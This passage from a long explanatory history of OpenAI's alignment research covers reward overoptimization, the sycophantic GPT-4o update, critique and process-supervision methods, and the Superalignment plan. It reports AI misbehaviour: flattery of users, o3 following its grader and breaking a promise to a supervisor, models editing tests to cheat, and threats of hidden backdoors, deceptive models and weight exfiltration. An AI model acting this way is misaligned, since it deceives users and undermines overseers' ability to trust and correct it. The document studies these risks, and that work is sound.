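| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

True quality peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, and then falls. With 24 million answers to choose from, the top-scoring answer is on average no better than one picked at random. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would keep optimizing. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

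Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. A single question shows what the averages hide. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the model's best answer out of 10 was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its gold score −0.34. (Single questions are noisy, and the gold score for this one recovered with still larger n.)

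Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one, but the researchers tried only two sizes. The most troubling finding for InstructGPT was that the penalty for drifting from the original model had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. If this holds generally, the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but does not get any more true quality out of it.

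Collecting fresh comparisons during training should do better. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the gold reward. This prediction follows from the formula and was not tested in the paper.

According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that tune a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. When feedback is the limiting factor, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.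 They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, √log M fit hardly better than log M, but both fit far better than growth in proportion to M, and on either curve the returns to feedback diminish steeply.

None of these experiments covers the failure that worried OpenAI most, which is human reviewers making mistakes. The gold model cannot make mistakes because its score defines quality. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

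### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In its August 2022 plan, OpenAI warned that its models might learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear instead of the truth. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, later behaved similarly. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

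OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report how much each change had contributed.

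The review before release also failed. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called that decision wrong.

The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, since it relied partly on the same clicks that had rewarded the model for being agreeable. For a similar reason, Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against having the labelers whose judgments trained a model also grade the finished version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly went against the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, which has a section against sycophancy.

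After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block releases over behavior problems even when user trials looked good. But the episode confirms the plan's prediction only in an easy case. Flattery is obvious to anyone who looks for it, and OpenAI recognized the problem within two days, whereas the hole in the large codebase would not have shown up that way.

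### Models that follow the grader

When the behavior that earns reward is also what developers want, a model that seeks reward acts the same as one that does what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tried to tell the two kinds of model apart. They studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

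Their method changes what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts for each belief and fine-tuned the model on them. In one set, graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another, while a second set reverses the two. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared what the copies did:

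gap = (how often the model uses style A when the grader wants A and users want B) − (how often it uses A when the grader wants B and users want A)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. For averages, the researchers used a logarithmic version of the gap, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The grader and the user have to disagree because a model that learns only that graders like double quotes may infer that users like them too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might then recognize a test.

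They first checked the method on three models trained to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to slightly favor the grader.

For o3, the average gap in favor of the grader across 14 coding evaluations grew during training. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The gap changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

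A further test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then giving it a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, the rate was 9%. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate before reading any documents was close to 87%, so the large change came from reading that graders reward honesty. In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, the model wrote that leadership regarded any broken promise as a failure, but that the grader would run tests an honest answer would not pass. It then broke the promise.

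The method also found a difference in models that Højmark and colleagues had not trained. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had let two models learn to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. With this training, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

This result is more worrying than the GPT-4o update, because the late o3 followed the grader even where it knew that its developers wanted something else. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended belief. The researchers also had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, so a model that shows no gap might still be seeking reward. Because the grader was an automated one for code, the experiment supports a broader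 version of the plan's prediction, about any source of reward, but does not directly test what models learn from human reviewers.

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, and the experiment does not show whether such training removes the tendency or only hides it. Højmark and colleagues feared that it only hides the tendency, because a model that seeks reward can learn what graders reward in safety training without changing what it pursues elsewhere. As preliminary support, they cited an earlier test of deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written rules. In that test, good behavior carried over to new situations less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training.

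## AI systems that help people evaluate, the plan's second part

For the second part of the plan, OpenAI trained models to help people judge work they would struggle to judge alone. By August 2022 it had published three projects of this kind: a model that summarizes books, a model that answers questions with quotes from the web, and a model that points out flaws in summaries. In May 2023 it added a study in which people labeled solutions to math problems one step at a time. Only the flaw-finding project compared people with and without AI help. In the book and web projects, labelers relied on text that a model had written or selected, but OpenAI did not measure whether this improved their judgments. In the math study, people labeled solutions without AI help, and the results measured how well models recognize correct solutions.

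### Judging a book without reading it

OpenAI's labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, arranged the work so that nobody had to read a whole book during training. A simple program cuts the book into about 200 pieces, and a version of GPT-3 summarizes each piece in roughly 100 words or fewer. The program then joins the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the same model summarizes each group. This repeats until a single summary remains, usually after three rounds of joining. The model also reads its summaries of earlier parts so that it can follow the story.

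The training used ordinary RLHF, with example summaries and comparisons. At the lowest level, labelers checked summaries against the text of the book. At higher levels, they checked summaries against the model's own summaries from the level below, so checking took minutes instead of hours. This is a simple case of recursive reward modeling, because a model's earlier work helps people judge its later work. In the time they took to produce about 100,000 examples and comparisons, the labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

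The faster evaluation could let errors through, because labelers were told to judge a summary only against the text the model had received. If a lower-level summary contained an error, they would reward the model for repeating it. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the original text, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens at once, and the extra checking would have made the labelers' task harder.

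For the final test, which did not depend on the model's help, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, none of which GPT-3 had seen in training. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, about the average for summaries written by people, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). About another 15% received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still clearly worse than people's.

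One version of the model was trained only on the opening of each book, up to the first joined summary. It summarized whole books about as well as a version trained on every level. This supports the hope that models extend what they learn from easy judgments to hard ones, but it also means that feedback at the higher levels, where labelers depended on the model's help, added little. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. They did find that labelers agreed with each other less when they worked from less coherent summaries, so poor assistance made the feedback noisier.

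The model's typical mistakes came from splitting the book into passages. Many summaries read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the surrounding chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A slow build-up of love or resentment can also be lost if each sign of it is too minor for a chapter summary.

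### Evidence that the model selects

Factual answers are also slow to check, since a labeler may have to research a subject before judging a single sentence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 supply the evidence. They gave it a text-only web browser with commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll and quote a passage. After up to 100 actions, the model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted and cited them. Labelers then compared pairs of answers, partly by how well the sources supported each one. Judging whether sources support a claim is easier than finding out whether the claim is true, and researchers can write clearer instructions for it.

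Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why society considers some words bad. The model learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 examples from people using the same browser. A reward model then learned from about 16,000 comparisons and picked the best of 64 answers to each question. Labelers preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Imitation alone should not get a model past 50%, so the feedback probably improved the answers.

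Judges preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this comparison, the researchers removed all citations and hired new contractors, who received minimal instructions, to make the judges more like ordinary readers. Because the judges saw no citations, the 69% result is not evidence that quoted sources help people judge. Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% result more meaningful because the judges in that comparison could check facts against sources, and because many Reddit answers had taken their writers little effort.

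On a set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. The model sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and once answered that a wish can come true through the power of thought.

The method's weakness is that the same model writes the answer and selects the evidence. Training rewards it for choosing passages that labelers find convincing, even if a fair selection would point the other way. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. They suggested debate as a remedy, with models searching for evidence on both sides. They also pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source. WebGPT couldn't do this because it could only send searches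 and follow links.

### Assistants that point out flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran the one experiment that measured how AI help affects human evaluators. The task was to summarize what a text says about a given topic, such as the setting of a short story. The researchers trained a language model to imitate thousands of critiques that labelers had written of such summaries. The same model also learned to write summaries, rate how likely a summary was to contain a flaw, and rate whether a critique was helpful.

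In the experiment, labelers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a serious flaw. With help, labelers found about 50% more flaws without spending noticeably longer on each summary. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor.

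The misleading summaries help show whether labelers were finding more real flaws or just accepting whatever the model suggested, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong. One summary said that soldiers had taken a girl's mother away, when in the original text they had taken her father. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, so even with help they missed it more than half the time. The writers of these summaries also judged the labelers' other criticisms. They considered 71% valid when labelers had help and 73% when they did not, which suggests that help did not make labelers much less careful.

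In an earlier, less encouraging experiment, the researchers tried to help labelers choose the better of two summaries, the judgment RLHF normally uses. They treated the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the right answer. Human-written critiques made a single labeler measurably more accurate, but the gain from the model's critiques was small enough to be noise, and the researchers abandoned this design. They also never trained the summarizer on assisted judgments, so the project showed that people notice more with help, but not that training on those judgments improves a model.

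A former colleague of the OpenAI team reviewed the work in a forum post, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The reviewer thought the work was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI in a realistic setting, and considered the misleading summaries its cleanest test. But the reviewer called it "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach would work for alignment in practice.

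In its post with the same title (2022), OpenAI said the main limitation was that people understand these summaries well and need only about 10 minutes to evaluate one. The model was no more capable than its human evaluators, and it had learned to criticize from the same pool of labelers it was helping. It could remind them of things they would have noticed on a more careful reading, but the plan requires an assistant that finds flaws its users could not have found, like the hole in the codebase.

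### Flaws that a model detects but does not report

An assistant helps only if it mentions the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well the model could generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and explain what was wrong with them. To put these abilities on one scale, they had the model write two answers to a question and measured the quality of the answer that each method would select:

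- Generation: take an answer at random.
- Discrimination: take the answer that the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- Critique: have the model criticize both answers and a person judge how serious each criticism is, then take the answer with the milder one.

One measure was how often the selected answer beat the first of the two. A random choice scores 50%. A perfect choice scores 75%, because the first answer is already the better one half the time, and selecting it counts as a tie.

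For summaries, discrimination and critique both beat a random choice, but discrimination did better. The difference stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest.

A model might give a program a poor rating because of a security hole but mention only a badly named variable in its critique. The model has information about the hole, since the hole changed its rating, but the reviewer never receives that information and approves the program. If there were no gap between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it reports, it could explain what was wrong with every answer it rated as bad, and misleading answers would be much easier to catch.

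A gap does not prove that the model is withholding criticism, or even that it could describe the flaw. The model may detect flaws it can't describe, much as people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to say how. Its rating may also rest on an irrelevant clue. Some labelers wrote worse summaries than others, so a model could predict a flaw from a labeler's style without finding one in the summary.

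The gap also varied across several tasks in which a program could check every answer and critique. Discrimination was ahead in a logic puzzle, but critique was ahead in adding large numbers and in a reading test. The comparison favors critique because a person, or in these tasks a program, confirms that the criticism is valid, whereas the rating relies on the model alone.

Critiques can sometimes reveal flaws that ratings would miss. If no labeler knows about a certain kind of security hole, a model that learns from their ratings will rate programs with that hole as safe. A model that learns to write critiques people can verify might still describe the hole, because a person who reads the description can check it. This is one of the better arguments for the plan's second part, but Saunders and colleagues offered it as speculation and did not test it.

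The researchers tested a simple form of debate without people. The model had to tell an honest summary from a deliberately misleading one. It either rated the summaries directly or compared them by how helpful it judged its best critique of each to be. The critique method improved when the model had more critiques to choose from, but it never matched direct rating. The researchers cautioned that the model may have favored petty criticisms over serious ones.

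In its August 2022 plan, OpenAI said it was creating a harder set of coding tasks, which people could not evaluate reliably without help, and hoped to release it soon. The data it published with the four projects covers summaries, web answers and math solutions, but no such coding tasks. Its researchers later extended critiques to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024).

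### Checking solutions one step at a time

A laboratory may be tempted to train on a model's ratings alone if they are better than its explanations. Saunders and colleagues warned that nobody would understand how systems trained this way would behave in new situations. They recommended developing methods that reward reasoning people can follow, even if these methods performed worse at first. A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that such a method performed better in mathematics.

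They compared two ways of training a reward model to recognize correct solutions. In outcome supervision, the reward model learns only whether a solution's final answer is right, which a program can usually check. In process supervision, it learns from a label on each step. The difference matters when invalid reasoning leads to a correct answer. For example, someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, so outcome supervision rewards the invalid method.

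A version of GPT-4 trained without RLHF wrote the solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. They knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution and no AI assistant, though a reward model chose which solutions they saw. It favored solutions that it rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since these had to contain a mistake it had missed. OpenAI publicly released the dataset, called PRM800K, which after filtering contained about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

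The process-supervised reward model estimates the probability p that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A ten-step solution with a 99% estimate for every step scores about 0.90. If the estimate for one step falls to 10%, the score falls to about 0.09, and the reviewer can see which step caused the drop.

For the test, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems held out from training, and the reward model selected one. With process supervision, the selected solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. Outcome supervision did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and fell further behind process supervision as the number of solutions grew. The researchers found a similar pattern on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, this time with 100 solutions per problem:

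| Exam | Process supervision | Outcome supervision | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All 234 problems | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, however, so the kind of label was not the only difference between them. To isolate the effect of the label, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller models on identical solutions and had the large process-supervised model supply the labels in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done with their gold reward model. Process supervision did better than outcome supervision with every amount of data. It also did better than outcome labels from the large model, which penalized correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. In these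 simulations, choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

Earlier work by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had found the two methods about equally good on grade-school math. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between the two studies' results mainly to scale, because they also found little advantage from step labels when they had few of them. They explained the advantage at larger scale by the information in each label. Most attempts at a hard problem fail somewhere, so learning where an attempt failed is more useful than learning only that it failed.

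OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also presented the result as good for alignment. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas outcome supervision may reward any method that reaches the right answer. If the safer method also performs better, it has a "negative alignment tax", and laboratories have a commercial reason to adopt it. OpenAI limited this claim to mathematics.

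The experiments support the claim about performance. A LessWrong post with the same title, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, pointed out that they did not test safety, which OpenAI argued for only by analogy. The researchers trained reward models to select solutions but did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they could not find out whether that model would become more honest or learn to write steps that merely looked right to the reward model. Mathematics is also a favorable case because labelers knew the final answer and could usually tell whether a step followed, but a step in an alignment argument may be as hard to judge as the conclusion.

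Later researchers kept step labels but looked for cheaper ways to get them. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several methods that need no human labels. One estimates a step's quality by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reaches the right answer. LeanPRM itself uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process-supervised models typically fail to generalize to harder problems beyond MATH and an easier set of school problems, and that they do worse than language models that write critiques.

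Process supervision did not become the standard way to train reasoning, despite its negative alignment tax. According to *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards only the outcome, and the scores that process reward models give to individual steps are often noisy.

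## July 2023: the Superalignment program and the automated alignment researcher

On July 5, 2023, Leike and OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company would try to figure out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and they wrote that OpenAI had no way to control it. They proposed to start with the third part of the 2022 plan. A new team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on vast computing power. This researcher would help align a somewhat more capable system, which would help align the next, and so on up to superintelligence.

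### Three steps and five lines of research

OpenAI divided the work of aligning the first automated researcher into three steps, which contained five lines of research:

1. Develop a training method that keeps working on tasks people find hard to evaluate. One source of training signal was scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI. The other was generalization, which meant understanding and controlling how models extend what they learn under supervision to tasks nobody can supervise.
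2. Validate the trained model with automated searches for problematic behavior (robustness) and for problematic internals (automated interpretability).
3. Stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the methods detect the worst kinds of misalignment (adversarial testing).

In the example of the large codebase, an assistant would point out the security hole to the reviewer, and good generalization would lead the model to avoid such holes in code that nobody reviews. Interpretability tools might find signs that the model internally represented the code as insecure. For the stress test, researchers would train a model to plant holes and see whether their other methods exposed the model.

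The program kept the main idea of the 2022 plan but changed most of what surrounded it:

| | August 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| System to align in the end | AGI | Superintelligence |
| Automated alignment research | Third of three parts | The goal of the program |
| AI-assisted evaluation | Second part | One means of training the automated researcher |
| Human feedback | First part, and a building block for the rest | Named as a method that will not scale |
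| Interpretability and robustness | Gaps that OpenAI admitted | The two means of validation |
| Generalization | No research line | Second source of training signal |
| Deliberately misaligned models | None | The final test |
| New ideas | Probably not needed to build a useful research system | Breakthroughs needed |
| Deadline | None | Four years |

OpenAI's call for breakthroughs in 2023 was less of a reversal than it looks, because in 2022 it had counted on existing ideas only to build a useful research system, not to solve alignment for good. The breakthroughs were for controlling superintelligence, and the automated researcher was supposed to help find them. OpenAI chose this harder target because it did not know how fast AI would develop.

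Relying on generalization was a bigger change. Leike told Filan that he had originally wanted to avoid it by having people check a random sample of everything a model did, so that the unchecked tasks were of the same kind as the checked ones. Sutskever had kept asking what would be possible if researchers understood generalization well enough to say something about tasks of a different kind. A group led by Collin Burns had recently begun experiments on this. They split existing datasets into easy problems, defined as those a small model gets right, and harder ones, and looked for ways to make a large model accurate on both.

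The plan now gave interpretability a definite role, which Vojta Kovarik had looked for but not found in the 2022 version. Leike still considered interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient. He thought there was a good chance of solving alignment from behavior alone, but that it would be crazy not to look inside a network when researchers can measure and alter every value in it. He would have been impressed by a tool that revealed something new about a reward model the size of GPT-4, but he did not think any existing interpretability result on language models was that useful yet.

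### What the automated researcher would do

Leike used "human-level" to describe a system whose mix of skills could differ from a person's. GPT-4 already knew more facts than any person but was worse than people at arithmetic. He told Filan that he expected AI to take over research one type of task at a time, while people moved to the tasks that remained. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of research tasks. Output can grow at most about 100-fold if people still do 1% of the work, and about 1,000-fold if they do 0.1%. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Leike said the system to be aligned would be roughly as smart as the smartest people doing alignment research.

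He sorted the tasks into two groups. The first was ordinary machine learning work, such as programming experiments, running them and looking at the results. He expected the rest of the field to automate this without his team. The second was deciding what to work on, such as which experiment would improve scalable oversight or what to do after finishing a paper. The team's job was to automate the second group, where experts disagreed about almost everything. The team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not very useful.

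To keep the system free of long-term goals, Leike wanted people to give it small, self-contained tasks and combine the results. Filan saw a conflict between this and automating 99.9% of the research, because choosing the next experiment well seems to require knowing how it serves the larger aim. Leike answered that researchers could put the larger aim in the prompt. In training, a person would reward a suggestion for looking better than anything they could have thought of, without waiting years to see whether the project succeeded. A system trained on such judgments might be less capable than one trained on final results, a drawback Leike accepted. But John Wentworth had said that a system could learn to exploit people's judgments about which research directions look good.

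Filan then asked what problems would be left for the researcher if OpenAI first had to align something that smart. Leike expected it to start by aligning the next version of itself, rather than superintelligence. That version could then bring more intelligence to a wider range of approaches. He imagined that the final solution would look quite different from current methods and might include formal guarantees, though he said nobody knew what it would be.

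### Catching bad research

Leike told Filan that the danger was a system that could present techniques that would give it or a related system more power once people adopted them. The first defense was the critique model from the plan's second part. To measure how well it worked, he wanted to extend the test that Saunders and colleagues had run on misleading summaries. Researchers would plant a subtle flaw in a copy of some piece of work and show reviewers either the original or the flawed copy at random, with or without AI help.

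Leike also wanted to keep measuring the gap between the flaws a model detects and the flaws it reports. If a model hides a backdoor in code it writes, a second copy of that model should be able to recognize it, and would probably report it if the gap is small. This assumes that training can bring out any information the model has. In a deliberately simplified calculation, Leike supposed that a single neuron registered whether code was bad. The number of examples needed to identify that neuron would be the logarithm of the number of neurons, or about 30 for a billion neurons.

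Filan objected that people could accidentally train an assistant whose critiques only sound good, use it to train the next one, and become steadily better at finding things that only seem like problems. Leike called this an important concern and one of the main things to find out. He wanted to deliberately train a deceptive model and measure how much effort it took to get the model past the reviewers.

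Filan also mentioned sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts work with an AI on, say, legal questions, and experts then check whether it fooled them. OpenAI had tried something similar with people who could not program, and they did not know what to ask. In alignment research, the experts also disagree and may be wrong. Leike preferred planted flaws because researchers only need to know that one version is worse than the other. When Filan pointed out that a model might plant something that only looks like a flaw, Leike conceded that the comparison did not provide real ground truth. It also cannot include mistakes that no human or AI has thought to plant, and a new field is likely to have many of them.

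The second defense was to keep some tests out of training, because a model trained to pass a test may learn to pass it without becoming aligned. Leike separated training methods from validation methods such as interpretability. He also suggested training one model with scalable oversight and another to generalize from easy problems, then having each check the other's answers.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that validation tests select against only the problems they can detect, so the rest survive. Leike replied in the comments that the damage depends on how often developers use the test results. If they submit one model a week to the interpretability team and learn only whether it passed, the training process receives at most one bit of information about the tools each week. It would receive far more if developers trained a new model every day and kept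 whatever settings pleased the team. The laboratory would have to limit this feedback through the way it organizes its work, and keep to the limit when a model fails and the company wants to release it.

For the stress test, Leike wanted models that lie consistently in pursuit of something harmless. A model might secretly try to get a person to say a certain phrase or run a command that does nothing. He compared this to hiring someone to break into a building and shake the owner's hand. The team would not train models to copy themselves out of the company's computers, because a model might succeed.

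### Whether AI can stop at human level

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, told Reuters that OpenAI had to solve alignment before it built human-level AI, or it would not control that AI. Leike answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that aligning a human-level system well enough to do alignment research is much easier than solving alignment once and for all. Leahy called this sensible, according to Mowshowitz, and asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was human-level and no more.

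Leike replied to Mowshowitz that language models move fairly slowly through the range of human ability. He put GPT-4 at about the level of a well-read undergraduate and expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research without being superhuman at everything. He told Filan that the order in which models gain skills is what matters. Researchers can measure how good a model is at lying coherently, or at persuading an engineer to copy the model's parameters out of the company, and compare this with how much it helps with alignment research. This comparison is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that models become useful for that research before they gain the dangerous skills.

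Mowshowitz also compared the plan to the game of telephone. If people align one system, which aligns a second, which aligns a third, each passes its flaws to the next. Leike thought this misdescribed the process, because if the first system invents a better technique and people use it to train the next system, people are still doing the aligning. He compared this to the history of compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Programmers wrote a minimal compiler in machine code and used it to build a better one. But compiler writers can check each version's output, and Leike's answer works only if people can judge a new alignment technique equally well.

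The researcher Nora Belrose asked why OpenAI did not work directly on the three steps, since building an automated researcher seemed to her the same as building AGI. Leike intended to leave building such a system to others and have his team work only on how to align it. He told Filan that AI might well improve itself very quickly, and that only automated researchers, doing thousands of years' worth of work each week, could then keep alignment from falling behind.

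Wei Dai asked whether researchers had lost interest in debate and related methods because of obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that even an honest debater cannot locate the faulty one. Leike had never expected these methods to scale indefinitely and did not expect the problem to hold up the automation of alignment research any time soon. Christiano broadly agreed, but was more worried about judging AI by the results of its actions. A system rewarded for results may get the highest reward by seizing control of the sensors that report them. If people judge its proposals beforehand instead, they will reject good ones that they do not understand.

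### What would count as success

The program's four-year deadline was mid-2027. Leike told Filan that by mid-2025 the team should know which techniques it could use to align the automated researcher, leaving mostly engineering work. The researcher should be mostly finished by mid-2026, which left about a year for it to help solve the rest of the alignment problem. Leike had chosen four years because it was ambitious but achievable, and soon enough to be useful if AI progressed quickly.

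OpenAI said in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that it was solved. Leike added that independent auditors should check the result, because his team was part of OpenAI and it is easy to convince yourself of what you have an incentive to believe. If the team failed, it would tell the public and decide what to do next. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller demanded a binding commitment to stop work on more capable AI in that case, a commitment OpenAI had not made.

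Leike was more worried about an unclear result than a plain failure. He described a company that loses a billion dollars for every week it delays a new system. The system is probably aligned, but a few experts still have doubts. They ask for one week and then another, and their tests remain inconclusive. He thought better measurements would prevent this. But when Yudkowsky asked how the team would know it was failing, Leike's answers included how well the alignment of GPT-5 went. Mowshowitz called it fatal to measure progress on superintelligence this way. Leike replied that the techniques have to start working on some system before the final one, and that GPT-5 was a good place to look.

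Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Traders on a play-money prediction market put the team's chance of succeeding within four years, a harder task, at 15%. Leike was optimistic partly because RLHF had worked so well, when in 2017 he had thought it might fail. Christiano did not count such successes as good news, because he had strongly expected them, and he noted that Leike did not list what had gone badly. By mid-2026, forecasters on Metaculus saw a 1% chance that OpenAI would announce success by June 30, 2027.

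### Computing power, staff and grants

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" in the summary of its announcement. In the body, it added "over the next four years" to that phrase and said the computing power was for solving superintelligence alignment. Leike told both interviewers that "secured to date" covered everything OpenAI had access to and everything it had ordered. He told Wiblin that the computing power was for the problem, so other teams might use much of it.

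The pledge was for a fixed amount of computing power, though many readers took it to mean a fifth of OpenAI's total. If that total had doubled every year, an amount equal to 20% of it in 2023 would have been 1.25% four years later. Leike considered the pledge the largest investment anyone had made in alignment, and was confident that the team would get more computing power if it could show a good use for it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, agreed that no leading laboratory or government had committed as much, but noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested committing about half of a laboratory's resources. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received the promised amount.

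The team began with about 20 people. Leike expected it to have perhaps 30 by the end of the year and probably never more than 100, because AI would do most of the work. The team grew out of the half of OpenAI's alignment team that studied future problems. The other half had worked on aligning current models, and after ChatGPT's success that work had spread to other teams, probably involving more than a hundred people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had commented on the 2022 plan from outside, was now a member and helped with the announcement.

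Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted that OpenAI's culture would push the team toward work with immediate commercial value. Leike expected some of the team's work, particularly scalable oversight, to have such value, but said most of it, such as interpretability and generalization, probably would not.

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered outside researchers $10 million in funding, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* pointed out that at least half of the money came from Schmidt's philanthropic organization.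 The first research topic listed was weak-to-strong generalization, the question of what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor.

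## Weak models supervising strong ones: the December 2023 experiments

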